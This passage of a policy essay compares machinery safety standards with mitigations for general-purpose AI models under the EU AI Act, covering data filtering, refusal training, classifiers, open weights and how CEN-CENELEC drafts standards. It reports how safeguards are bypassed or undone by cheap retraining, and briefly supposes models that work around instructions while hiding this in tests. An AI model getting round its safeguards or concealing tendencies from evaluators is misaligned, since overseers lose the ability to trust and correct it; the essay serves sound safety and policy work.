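The insurers ran a new survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* ("current figures on tampering") puts the share of machines with defeated safeguards at 27 percent. That doesn't prove an improvement on 37 percent, because the first survey covered devices and the second covered machines, in a wider range of industries. The insurers also recruited respondents through trade fairs, magazines and social media, so people with a tampering problem may have been more likely to take part. Still, 57 percent of respondents thought tampering had declined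 over ten years, and 19 percent thought it had grown. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) gives an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from defeated safeguards.

The differences between types of safeguard are more useful than the total:

| Type of safeguard | Respondents who said people defeat it often or constantly |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as interlocked doors | 45% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences and covers | 32% |
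| Light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure-sensitive mats | 15% |

A light barrier is no closer to the source of the danger than a fence. DGUV's explanation is that people usually find such devices less of a nuisance while they work. If that is right, whether a safeguard stays in use depends on how little it interferes with the job, and ISO's draft does ask designers to minimize that interference.

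### Whether people follow warnings

Experiments on warnings have given fairly consistent results since the 1970s. In 1977 Alan Dorris and Jerry Purswell gave 100 students a hammer with a warning label and asked them to drive in nails. None noticed the label. Ten years later Michael Wogalter and colleagues reported a field experiment in which a sign told people that a door was broken and asked them to use another. Nearly everyone used the other door when it was right beside the broken one, but hardly anyone did when it was further away.

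When Eli Cox and colleagues pooled the available experiments on warnings in 1997, they found that people behaved more safely with a warning than without one. But most of the experiments used brief, unfamiliar tasks. A press operator sees the same sign every day for years, which probably makes it less effective, and such experiments rarely last long enough to measure that.

### Reviews of the hierarchy of controls

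Safety professionals outside machine design use a longer version of the same order, called the hierarchy of controls. It has five levels, in order of preference: eliminating the hazard, substituting something less dangerous, engineering controls such as guards, working procedures, and personal protective equipment. The first two levels correspond roughly to ISO's step one, and the third to step two. The last two depend on the kind of instructions that ISO puts in step three.

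In 2022, Johnny Dyreborg and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of measures to prevent workplace accidents. They found that engineering controls were more effective than attempts to change workers' attitudes and behaviour, particularly when the controls worked without anyone having to decide to use them. A 2015 analysis by Lukman Tarigan and colleagues allows a more direct comparison for needle injuries in hospitals. Injuries fell by about a third after staff training alone, by about half after the introduction of safer devices alone, such as needles that retract or cover themselves, and by about 60 percent after both. Much of this research compares injuries before and after a change, so other changes at the same time may explain part of the effect.

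Neither review tested whether design beats guarding. Engineering controls include guards, and a needle that covers itself is arguably a guard too. A protective frame on a tractor is certainly a safeguard in ISO's scheme, since the tractor is still as likely to overturn. Sweden made such frames compulsory on new tractors in 1959, and over the next three decades the rate of deaths from overturning fell by more than 90 percent. The frame is always there, and the driver doesn't have to think about it. The evidence for putting warnings last is therefore strong. The case for putting design before guards rests mainly on the sensible but largely untested idea that a machine designed not to need a guard has none for people to bypass.

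### Three premises behind the order

ISO's reasoning depends on three facts about machines, and in another field any of them might not hold.

The first premise is that measures nearer the source of the danger last longer. One could check it by counting how many measures of each kind still work after some years in use. For machines, the surveys and experiments support the premise at the lower end of the order, where warnings do worst. The light barriers suggest that a measure also lasts when it does not inconvenience the user. If the premise failed elsewhere and built-in measures were as easy to undo as added ones, there would be little reason to prefer them.

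The second premise is that the designer can separate the hazard from the function. To test this, the designer can list what the product has to do and check which of its dangerous properties it needs for that. A press doesn't need sharp corners on its casing, but it does need a ram that can bend steel. ISO therefore bans sharp edges only as far as the purpose of the parts allows. If the designer cannot separate the two, step one can still reduce exposure, as the feeder did, but most of the risk reduction has to come from safeguarding.

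The third premise is that the designer controls the product in use, in the sense that the machine on the factory floor remains as designed. Most manufacturers rarely see a machine again after delivery, but its steel frame and motor stay the same unless somebody rebuilds it. Whether the premise holds depends on who can change the product afterwards, and how easily. Twelve minutes is enough to defeat a typical safeguard, and 21 percent of respondents to the later German survey had known a manufacturer's own staff to do so. Software makes changes easier still. ISO's draft covers remote updates that unlock an interlock, and it requires the person making such a change to confirm first that it creates no hazardous situation.

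## Applying the three steps to a general-purpose model

The AI Act applies its own version of the three-step method only to high-risk systems. Under *Article 9*, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". Where appropriate, it must then mitigate and control the risks that cannot be eliminated. Finally, it must give information to the companies that use the system and, where appropriate, train them.

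The AI Act's version of the three steps is a little looser than the one in machinery law. An earlier draft would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible, as machinery law does. The final text requires them to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible and to ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable. Even so, the provider of a hiring tool has to work through the steps in much the same order as the maker of a saw, while the provider of the general-purpose model inside the tool does not have to.

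### The Code's unranked list

Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but sets no order for the measures. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, published by the European Commission, lists measures, beginning with filtering training data, followed by monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. The list also includes tools that help others reduce the risk and techniques for a safe "ecosystem" of AI agents.

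The Code gives all of these as examples, so listing data filtering first has no legal effect. A provider may choose any of them, as long as its measures are appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", meaning deliberate attempts to defeat them. The only kind of filtering the Code describes removes data that could lead a model to behave badly, such as by misreporting its own reasoning. That description doesn't mention dangerous knowledge, but nothing prevents a provider from filtering it too.

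The Code's cycle of mitigating and reassessing resembles the loop in ISO 12100. But under ISO 12100, a machine designer must ask whether a design change could reduce a remaining risk before fitting a guard, while a signatory of the Code only has to ask whether the risk has become acceptable. The signatory can make the risk acceptable without changing the model, using only safeguards such as filters on its answers. Signatories must describe their mitigations and the limitations of each to the AI Office, but they need not explain why they chose a filter over a change to the model's training data.

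The drafters had a reasonable excuse, since they finished in July 2025, a month before the first large public experiment on filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data. A committee starting now would have much more evidence.

### Sorting real measures into the steps

One way to classify a measure is to ask how dangerous the model would be if the measure stopped working. If the model would be as dangerous as it was without the measure, the measure is a safeguard. A design measure makes the model itself less dangerous, which leaves less risk for safeguards to control.

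| Measure | Step | Nearest counterpart in machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Design | A weaker motor |
| Not training a skill, or not connecting a tool | Design | A machine sold without a dangerous attachment |
| Not releasing the model | Design, with reservations | A feeder that keeps hands away from the press |
| Refusal training | Safeguarding | A speed limit in the control system |
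| Input and output classifiers | Safeguarding | A light curtain |
| Staged access | Safeguarding | A locked gate to which only trained fitters have the key |
| Monitoring | Safeguarding, as a complementary measure | An emergency stop |
| Model cards and usage policies | Information for use | The handbook |

Data filtering is a design measure rather than a guard, even though a classifier does the sorting. The classifier works on the data before the model exists, and nobody has to keep it running afterwards. The customer receives a model that never learned the material the classifier removed.

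Deciding not to train a skill also counts as design, but a model may learn the skill anyway. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on documents chosen for being in English, and the model still learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them. Leaving out a tool is more dependable, because a model with no access to a bank account cannot make a payment, whatever a user types. If the provider connects the account and makes the model ask for confirmation before each payment, the confirmation is a guard.

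Not releasing the model is the measure that fits least clearly under design. It counts as design because, like the press feeder, it reduces exposure, and keeping the model inside the company exposes the fewest people. But the company's staff may still use the model, a thief may copy it, and the board can later reverse the decision. Machine designers would probably see non-release as what a company does when all three steps have failed, which is also roughly its role in the Code.

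Classifiers in this sense are separate, usually smaller models that read a request or an answer and block it if it looks dangerous. Like a light curtain, they detect and stop, but a dangerous question is much harder to recognise than a hand. With staged access, the provider first opens the model, or its riskier abilities, only to people it has vetted, without changing the model itself.

Monitoring belongs with the classifiers if it can stop an answer before the user sees it. Reviewing conversations afterwards and closing accounts is closer to an emergency stop, since it may come too late to prevent the first incident but can prevent later ones.

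A developer's model card describes a model's abilities, test results and limitations, and its usage policy tells customers what they may not do with the model. Both are instructions. The Code mentions changes to licences and usage restrictions among the ways to restrict a model's release, but a licence that forbids weapons work does not stop anyone who ignores it. A usage policy constrains such people only when the provider enforces it by closing accounts, which is a measure from step two.

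### Refusal training: design or guard?

Almost every company that offers a chatbot trains it to refuse dangerous requests, usually after the model has learned most of what it knows. Developers do this by rewarding refusals or showing the model examples of them.

There is a decent case for calling refusal training a design measure, because it changes the model's weights and so is part of the product in a way that a separate classifier is not. It has no separate part that someone could remove or switch off, and it seems to involve no guard or protective device.

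But the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports the view that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities it leaves intact. Refusal training is therefore a safeguard, even though it is part of the model, just as the revision of ISO 12100 treats a speed limit in the control system as a safeguard.

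The same goes for unlearning, which is meant to be a design measure. Developers try to remove knowledge from a finished model, but in most experiments a small amount of further training brings it back, which suggests that the method had mainly hidden it.

If refusal training counted as design, every provider could say that its existing practice completes the first step, and no provider would ever have to look at its data.

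The answer may be different for loss of control, where the hazard includes what the model tends to do, such as working around its instructions, as well as what it knows. Training that changed such a tendency would reduce the hazard itself, so it would count as design. But a model could behave well in tests either because training changed the tendency or because training only hid it. Until evaluators can tell the difference, it would be prudent to treat such training as a guard too.

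### What happens when the data leave a subject out

The closest equivalent to inherently safe design is filtering the pretraining data. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers test filtering by training some models from scratch on the complete data and others on filtered data, then comparing the results. Most use harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

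In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They listed terms linked to biological weapons and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their strict filter removed all flagged documents, 8 to 9 percent of the total. A milder version used a classifier to let harmless documents back in during the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

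They then tested the models on biology questions related to weapons, after removing questions that a model could answer by guessing. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46 percent, where chance gives 25. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

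An experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data. The model's score on a test of such knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, which cut its margin over random guessing by about a third. It did not get significantly worse at anything else the researchers tested. They used a smaller classifier because the most accurate one was too expensive to run over all the data.

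Filtering seems to work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as the stand-in and removed individual words and phrases from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, ended up about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was far less effective, equivalent to training with one-thirtieth of the computing power. With both methods, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew.

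The same happened with models trained on proteins instead of text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. As they enlarged the models, those trained on the filtered data achieved 99 percent of the usual improvement in predicting the effects of mutations on non-viral proteins, but only 36 percent on viral ones.

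O'Brien and colleagues tested how well the effect of filtering lasts by trying to teach their filtered models the missing subject, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, or pieces of words. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier protections. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, which a customer might do for innocent reasons, quickly undid the comparison method but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

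In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and also, at regular intervals during pretraining, trained the model to be worse at predicting some of the removed documents. For a model with about a billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge then took 20 times as much further training as after filtering alone. That was still only about 0.01 percent of the original training.

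All these models are small next to frontier models, and none of the tests measured whether a person could actually do harm with a model's help. More filtering also cannot stop a model from using facts supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the missing facts this way, the models used them well. This limitation matters more as models increasingly search the web instead of relying on what they learned in training.

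Filtering also seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, a distinction made in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In *No Safe Dose* (2026), an image generator trained on photographs with the unsafe ones filtered out still had an unsafe rate of 23 percent. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model learns precise facts from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost anything. Some developers have found that models resist harmful requests better if they have seen harmful text in training.

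Companies disclose little about how they filter training data. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its open-weights model. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies were "incredibly secretive" about such work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filtering for individual harms to future work.

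### How reliable the safeguards are

There are fewer measurements of safeguards for AI models than for machines, and they are harder to compare. In early 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers on 10,000 artificial attempts to obtain dangerous information. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. With the classifiers, the system blocked slightly more ordinary requests than without them and needed about a quarter more computation. In a public challenge that February, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels.

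At the end of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had examined. The time its experts needed to do so had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models.

These are real improvements, but classifiers that let through about one deliberate attempt in 23 are still far less reliable than a press's light curtain has to be. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since nobody on a factory floor spends hours looking for a movement that the light curtain misses. But attackers do search for such gaps in a model's safeguards, so a standard has to assume that some of them will succeed.

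### Useful and dangerous knowledge overlap

ISO's preference for design depends partly on the designer being able to separate the hazard from the product's purpose. With models, the dangerous ability is often the useful one. A model that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, and one that knows virology helps both vaccine makers and weapon makers.

In the experiments, the overlap caused trouble in closely related subjects. Biology, the field closest to medicine, suffered in Rathi and Radford's work and in Glarou and Jaggi's, and Chen and colleagues found that an aggressive filter for weapons material mostly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a choice between leaving in some dangerous text and throwing out some useful text.

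Dangerous and useful capabilities overlap to varying degrees in a model, as hazards and functions do in a machine. A general-purpose model needs biology, but most users would never notice if it lacked the details of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Filtering had almost no effect on distant subjects such as law and physics. Cyber offence is much less suitable for removal, because it is hard to remove the skill of finding flaws without making the model worse at programming.

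Providers may also be able to keep the knowledge in the model for some customers. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes experiments with AE Studio that gave each sensitive subject its own compartment in the model. Training on a virology text changed only the virology compartment. The researchers could then delete that compartment, or leave it in for a trusted laboratory. With four subjects, one training run produced 16 possible versions of the model. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a compartment worked about as well as never training on the subject. Anthropic has not used the method in its products and warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

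Where separation fails, most of the risk reduction moves to step two, as it did for the press.

### Further training can undo earlier training

The order of the three steps also assumes that measures close to the source of danger last longer than added ones. But anyone with a model's weights can train it further, so in this respect even the most thorough design measure is less permanent than a guard rail on a machine.

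Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest protein model's abilities for less than 80 dollars' worth of computing, and they estimate that one run against the models in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars. These figures exclude the cost of finding suitable data, which hardly matters for proteins because the data are mostly public, but may matter a great deal for dangerous know-how in text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the harmless collection of texts and questions they used cost its makers more than 200,000 dollars.

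The premise still holds as a comparison. Every experiment that tested both filtering and unlearning found that filtering lasted longer, often by a factor of ten or more. The three-step method needs only this comparison, because its order requires a designer to try the more durable kind of measure first, and that order can be right even if no measure lasts forever.

It is uncertain whether filtering's advantage grows with model size. Larger protein models needed more retraining, both in total and as a share of their original training, but Rathi and Radford found that the share fell as their models grew. If it also falls for frontier models, filtering will lose much of its value for them, and only experiments on larger models can settle this.

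*No Safe Dose* found that further training on exclusively safe pictures raised the rate of unsafe pictures produced by every version of the image generators it tested. A provider that filters its data and then continues to train the model therefore has to assess it again after that training, as a machine designer does after each change, and cannot rely on one check at release.

### Published weights leave the provider's control

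Finally, ISO's reasoning depends on the product staying as its maker designed it. When a provider runs a model on its own servers, this assumption if anything understates the provider's control. The provider sees the requests, can improve a classifier overnight and can withdraw the model the next day, whereas a press maker would have to send out a technician.

This weakens the case for putting design first. A guard that its maker monitors and repairs every day is more dependable than one on a factory floor, and may be a better use of resources than an experimental change to the training data.

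When the weights are published, by contrast, the provider's classifiers do not come with them, its monitoring ends once they are downloaded, and refusal training is easy to remove. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's post on the experiment it led, argues that suppressing knowledge after a model has learned it can only work where users reach the model through channels the developer monitors. Almost all of step two disappears, and users may never read a warning in the model card.

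A standard can still be useful for open-weight models, even though nobody controls them after release. A press maker also loses control of a press once it leaves the factory, so machinery law demands more of the product before then. The same approach seems right for models. The less a provider can do after release, the more it would have to show beforehand, including how the model behaves after somebody has deliberately retrained it. The Code already instructs signatories to take their release strategy into account when they choose mitigations.

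Filtering a model's training data does not by itself justify publishing its weights. O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, has since written that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight safety and worries that companies regard it as a robust solution. Publishing weights also affects other providers, because the Code exempts a model from the security commitments if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download.

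### The three steps and defence in depth

Many AI researchers would start instead from defence in depth, which means placing several safeguards between a hazard and the harm, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail together. Engineers use it for nuclear reactors and aircraft.

Experiments give good support for using several layers of mitigation. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Filtered models resisted retraining but still used dangerous facts that a user supplied. Circuit breaking made models resist using those facts, but retraining could undo it. Together the two methods covered more kinds of attack than either did alone, although no combination withstood every attack at once. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts,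 also recommends several layers of mitigation and lists external audits before release among its priorities.

As a basis for a standard, though, defence in depth doesn't specify which layer a provider should build first or how many are enough. A provider could add two more classifiers and a longer usage policy, and describe the result as depth without ever examining its training data. The layers may also fail together from a common cause, as the duplicate channels on a press can. If a provider trains its output classifier on the same examples as the model's refusals, a request that gets past one may well get past the other.

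The three-step order has a weakness. It comes from machinery design, where engineers know how to make a motor weaker. Nobody has yet publicly shown that filtering works on a frontier model, so a rule that always put filtering first could push providers to use crude filters that make their models worse at medicine without making them much safer.

Machine builders combine the three steps with duplication. The three steps determine where the designer must look first, and duplication makes the chosen guard reliable. A standard for models could do the same. It could require every provider to consider changes to the data and the tools first, measure their effect on a small test model, and record why it stopped there. For hosted models, it could then accept a strong set of independent safeguards. For published weights, it should demand far more from the first step, because hardly any later safeguards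 are available.

### Biological misuse through all three steps

Suppose a provider is preparing a large model for its own chat service. The hazard, as before, is that an untrained person could get effective help with a step that normally takes a specialist.

The provider begins with the training data. Biosecurity specialists decide which narrow topics to leave out, and the provider keeps general biology and medicine. It filters the data for the later stages of training as well as for pretraining, because the material could otherwise return in those stages. To find out how much the filter reduces the model's usefulness, it trains two small models, one with the filter and one without, and compares their answers to ordinary questions from biologists and doctors. It also decides not to connect the model to any service for ordering laboratory materials.

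The provider then assesses the risk again and finds that it has created a new hazard, as the press designer did with the feeder. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still answer questions about it. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, filtered models gave fluent but false answers to medical questions, which could harm a nurse or student who believed them. Teaching the model to decline questions in the missing field can reduce this risk. In the same experiment, models trained on data with words and phrases removed learned to refuse medical questions about twice as readily as unfiltered models, while those trained on data with whole documents removed began refusing unrelated questions too.

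Some risk remains, because the model can search the web and reason from what it finds. In step two, the provider therefore adds classifiers that check requests, answers and search results. A separate team builds them with its own data to make them reasonably independent. The provider also lets vetted laboratories use a version with fewer restrictions, and its staff review suspicious accounts. These safeguards will sometimes block legitimate researchers, so the provider offers a quick way to appeal.

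The provider writes the model card only after the first two steps. The card states which subject is missing from the model's knowledge, so that nobody builds an infectious-disease helpline on it. It also lists the safeguards that will not work if developers connect their own search tool. The usage policy forbids weapons work and warns that the provider closes the accounts of users who break this rule. These documents will not deter a determined attacker, so the provider does not count them as reducing the risk from one.

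Suppose the provider also wants to publish the weights of a smaller version. It cannot rely on the classifiers, the vetting or the reviews, so it hires specialists to retrain the filtered model on the missing subject and then repeats its tests with novices. If the retrained model gives the novices working help, and an attacker could afford the retraining, the provider should not publish the weights.

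## How CEN and CENELEC draft a standard, and what they count as a requirement

Even if one AI provider filters its training data, adds classifiers and tests the result on novices, its competitors can skip those steps until a committee writes them into a standard. CEN and CENELEC have a fixed procedure for writing the clauses of a standard, and the Commission has firm views on what a clause must look like before it can have legal effect. The procedure and the Commission's views both developed around products like saws and presses.

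### From the request to the vote

The Commission publishes a yearly programme of the subjects on which it wants standards and bases its requests on it. CEN-CENELEC's *From Policy to Practice* (2026), a set of training slides for committee officers, explains the next steps. CEN and CENELEC form a temporary group to look for problems in the draft request, such as a deadline that no committee could meet. They can then accept or refuse the request, but they cannot make acceptance conditional on funding or a later change of date. If they accept, they commit to delivering on time. Without a request, the Commission cannot cite the standard.

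The technical committee opens a work item for each standard, with a title, a scope and a timetable, and gives it to a working group. The national standards bodies appoint the group's experts, who at this stage give their own opinions and do not vote for their countries. The experts revise the working draft until they have tried to resolve every serious objection from any important group. Standards bodies call this consensus, and it can leave some members unhappy.

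The draft then goes to public enquiry. The national bodies publish it, normally for about twelve weeks, and anyone can send comments through them. A comment should name the clause it concerns and propose new wording. The working group goes through the comments one by one and records what it did with each, including those it rejects.

In the formal vote, the national bodies vote yes or no on a text that is open only to editorial corrections. To pass, the standard needs the support of at least 55 percent of the bodies voting, and their countries must have at least 65 percent of the population of all the countries voting. If it passes, every national body, including those that voted against it, must publish it unchanged as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The Commission then decides whether to cite it.

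### Annex Z and international texts

The Commission and manufacturers need to know which parts of a law a standard covers. CEN standards show this in a table, Annex ZA, that matches the legal requirements with clauses of the standard. CENELEC's version is Annex ZZ, and people in the field call both Annex Z.

The Machinery Directive, for example, requires woodworking machines to have a brake that stops the tool in a "sufficiently short time" if a worker could touch it while it runs down. In a standard for saws, Annex Z would match this requirement with the clause on braking, which sets the ten-second limit and describes how to measure the stopping time.

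A standard doesn't have to cover every requirement of the law, but its Annex Z must not list legal requirements that its clauses don't cover. CEN-CENELEC's slides also advise committees to cite particular clauses rather than whole chapters. The annex is formally "informative", so it sets no requirements of its own, but it shows how far the presumption of conformity extends. For Article 55 of the AI Act, the annex's list of legal requirements would be very short.

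The Vienna Agreement of 1991 lets CEN adopt ISO texts, and it also lets the two bodies develop a standard together and vote on it in parallel. CENELEC has a similar agreement with the IEC, ISO's electrical counterpart. The European committee adds Annex Z and any changes that EU law requires. These agreements save much duplicated work, but experts from Japan or the United States have little reason to draft with EU law in mind. CEN and CENELEC now require an early assessment of joint projects, while the text is still easy to change.

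The conditions for using international standards are stricter for AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), committees should not base harmonised standards on ISO or IEC texts unless these are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions and obligations. JTC 21 therefore could not simply adopt the international AI standards, as CEN had done with ISO 12100.

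### The assessment checklist

For many products, the European Commission relies on outside consultants to check a finished standard against the law. For the AI standards, it decided to use its own staff from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, but with the checklist it had agreed with CEN-CENELEC for the consultants. The Commission described the main criteria in its reply to the Ombudsman. A standard must be coherent with the legislation and avoid interpreting it. Its wording must leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests must be reproducible so that an assessor can verify compliance objectively. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the manufacturer's "competence or resources".

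The saw shows why these criteria make sense. "The blade shall stop quickly" leaves the manufacturer to decide what "quickly" means. "The blade shall stop within ten seconds" is better, but a heavy blade takes longer to stop than a light one, so two laboratories could get different results unless the standard specifies the test blade. "The manufacturer shall employ an experienced brake engineer" concerns the company, which could employ an excellent engineer and still sell a saw with a bad brake.

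Requirements on the product also make inspection easier, because inspectors can buy a saw in a shop and test it without visiting the factory. They are fairer to small firms too. A workshop with three employees may build a safe saw, and a rule requiring every manufacturer to have a separate safety department would drive it out of business without making its saws any safer.

### Duties about a company's conduct

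The duties on general-purpose models fit this checklist badly because they fall on the provider. The Code of Practice goes further and covers how the company is organized. Under Commitment 8, signatories must allocate four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

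The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about interpreting this one commitment. It analyses the text's wording, context and purpose, much as a court would, and ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist. A clause that needs so much interpretation would have trouble meeting the criterion on arbitrary choices.

A committee could rewrite some of the duties as requirements on the model, but not all of them:

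| Duty on the provider | Possible requirement on the product | What an inspector could do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | The model stays below a fixed limit in a specified test | Repeat the test |
| Mitigate the risk | The safeguards withstand a fixed number of hours of expert attack | Attack them again |
| Keep the model secure | The systems that hold the weights resist specified kinds of break-in | Attempt a break-in |
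| Report serious incidents | None | Compare the dates in the records with the deadline |
| Allocate responsibility | None | Read documents and interview staff |

A duty about conduct can be quite precise. An inspector can check an incident-reporting deadline of "within five days" as easily as a limit of "within ten seconds". Duties such as promoting a healthy risk culture are more of a problem, because nobody has a test for them that two inspectors would apply in the same way.

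Machinery practice is also less strict than the checklist suggests. ISO 12100 mostly describes how a designer should assess and reduce risk, and it sets few properties that a specific machine must have. Yet the European Commission (2023) included it in a published list of cited standards. ISO 12100 can be general because hundreds of more detailed standards specify distances, forces and stopping times. A general standard on how to assess frontier models would have no such detailed standards to supplement it.

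### How EN 18286 got through

EN 18286, the only AI standard that the Commission has cited so far, is almost entirely about the provider's organisation. It sets requirements for a quality management system, meaning the procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet the rules. The public enquiry draft, which the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, consists largely of sentences that begin "The provider shall". For example, the provider has to determine a strategy for complying with the law and define the scope of its system. Two of the headings are "Resources" and "Competence", which the checklist tells committees not to cover.

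The committee probably had no alternative, because Article 17 of the AI Act requires a quality management system, and describing a product cannot cover that requirement. The Commission had also accepted this approach in advance, since its request lists quality management as the ninth of ten subjects and allows "process-based" specifications as well as technology-based ones. The checklist guides the assessors, but the Act takes precedence over it.

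The same argument would probably remove a formal obstacle to a standard for Article 55, since those duties also fall on the provider. But the checklist concentrated on products for a good reason. An auditor can confirm that a provider has a written procedure for testing its hiring software and that staff follow it, yet the software may still discriminate if the procedure is poor.

EN 18286 therefore depends on the standards that should accompany it. Its draft leaves product safety to cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or the provider's own solutions. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first building blocks, alongside standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging. As of October 2026, JTC 21 was still working on those other standards. A provider can now follow a cited standard for its management system, but no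 cited standard covers how accurate or robust its product has to be.

ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, welcomed EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". That description is fair but incomplete, and consumers do gain something when a company has to record complaints and report incidents. The draft also defines harm much more broadly than machinery standards do, including interference with fundamental rights and damage to property or the environment. A note adds psychological, societal and economic harm.

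### One clause, written twice

Suppose the Commission requests a standard for Article 55, and a working group starts with the evaluation of biological risks. A first attempt might read:

> The provider shall regularly evaluate the model for dangerous biological capabilities, using appropriate state-of-the-art methods and suitably qualified personnel.

Few drafters would object to this clause, which is why such clauses survive. But "regularly" could mean every week or every second year, "appropriate" lets the provider under assessment choose the method, and "suitably qualified" describes only the provider's staff. A provider could comply by asking the model twenty multiple-choice questions and filing the answers.

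A verifiable version is longer:

> The model, as offered to the public, shall not increase the success rate of untrained testers by 10 percentage points or more. Check this before release and after any further training, as follows. An independent body recruits 240 adults without laboratory training and divides them at random into two equal groups. Both groups may use the internet, and one may also use the model. Each tester has eight hours to complete a planning task of the difficulty set out in Annex A, which the body draws from a set that the provider has not seen. Two specialists, who do not know which group a tester belongs to, judge whether the plan would work. The model passes if the upper limit of the one-sided 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the groups is below 10 percentage points.

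The requirement now applies to the model, and a second laboratory could repeat the test. The 10-point figure should come from the Commission's request.

The group would soon find that a precise result requires many testers. Suppose that one tester in ten succeeds without the model, and that the model gives no help. With only 20 testers in each group, this harmless model would fail more often than not, because the result would be so uncertain that the upper limit would usually exceed 10 points. With 120 in each group, it would still fail about one time in six. Those testers would spend 1,920 hours on their tasks, roughly a working year for one person, and judging their plans would take more time.

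A cheaper test would need a looser limit. With a limit of 20 points, about 60 testers would be enough, instead of 240. A committee whose members will have to pay for the testing may well prefer 20 points.

The test also measures planning but not laboratory work, so the precise clause addresses only part of the risk. The vague clause covers the whole subject, but only in the sense that it doesn't exclude anything.

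### The AI timetable since 2023

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, while Parliament and governments were still negotiating the AI Act. JTC 21 therefore spent its first year drafting standards for a law whose text kept changing. The deadline was April 2025, but in September 2024 CEN and CENELEC told the Commission that the work was significantly late.

In February 2025, two months before the deadline, the Commission had about a dozen officials review all the drafts against the checklist. They found serious problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards related to each other, and how the committee had structured them and set their scope.

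JTC 21 missed the deadline. On 23 June 2025 the Commission issued a new request, which described the subject as technically complex and novel and set a deadline of 31 August. The new deadline was never realistic, because it was ten weeks away and a public enquiry normally takes longer than that. Even the quickest draft, on quality management, did not reach its enquiry until the autumn.

In mid-October the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on emergency measures, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. If a draft passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote,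 and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version.

One objection is that working groups have much less influence if they may only comment on a finished draft, but the delay in dealing with comments seems more serious. Suppose a patients' organisation points out during the enquiry that a test for medical software misses a dangerous fault. Normally the working group would have to deal with the comment before the vote. Under the emergency measures, the Commission might cite the standard with the flawed test still in it, and providers could rely on that version until the next one was ready.

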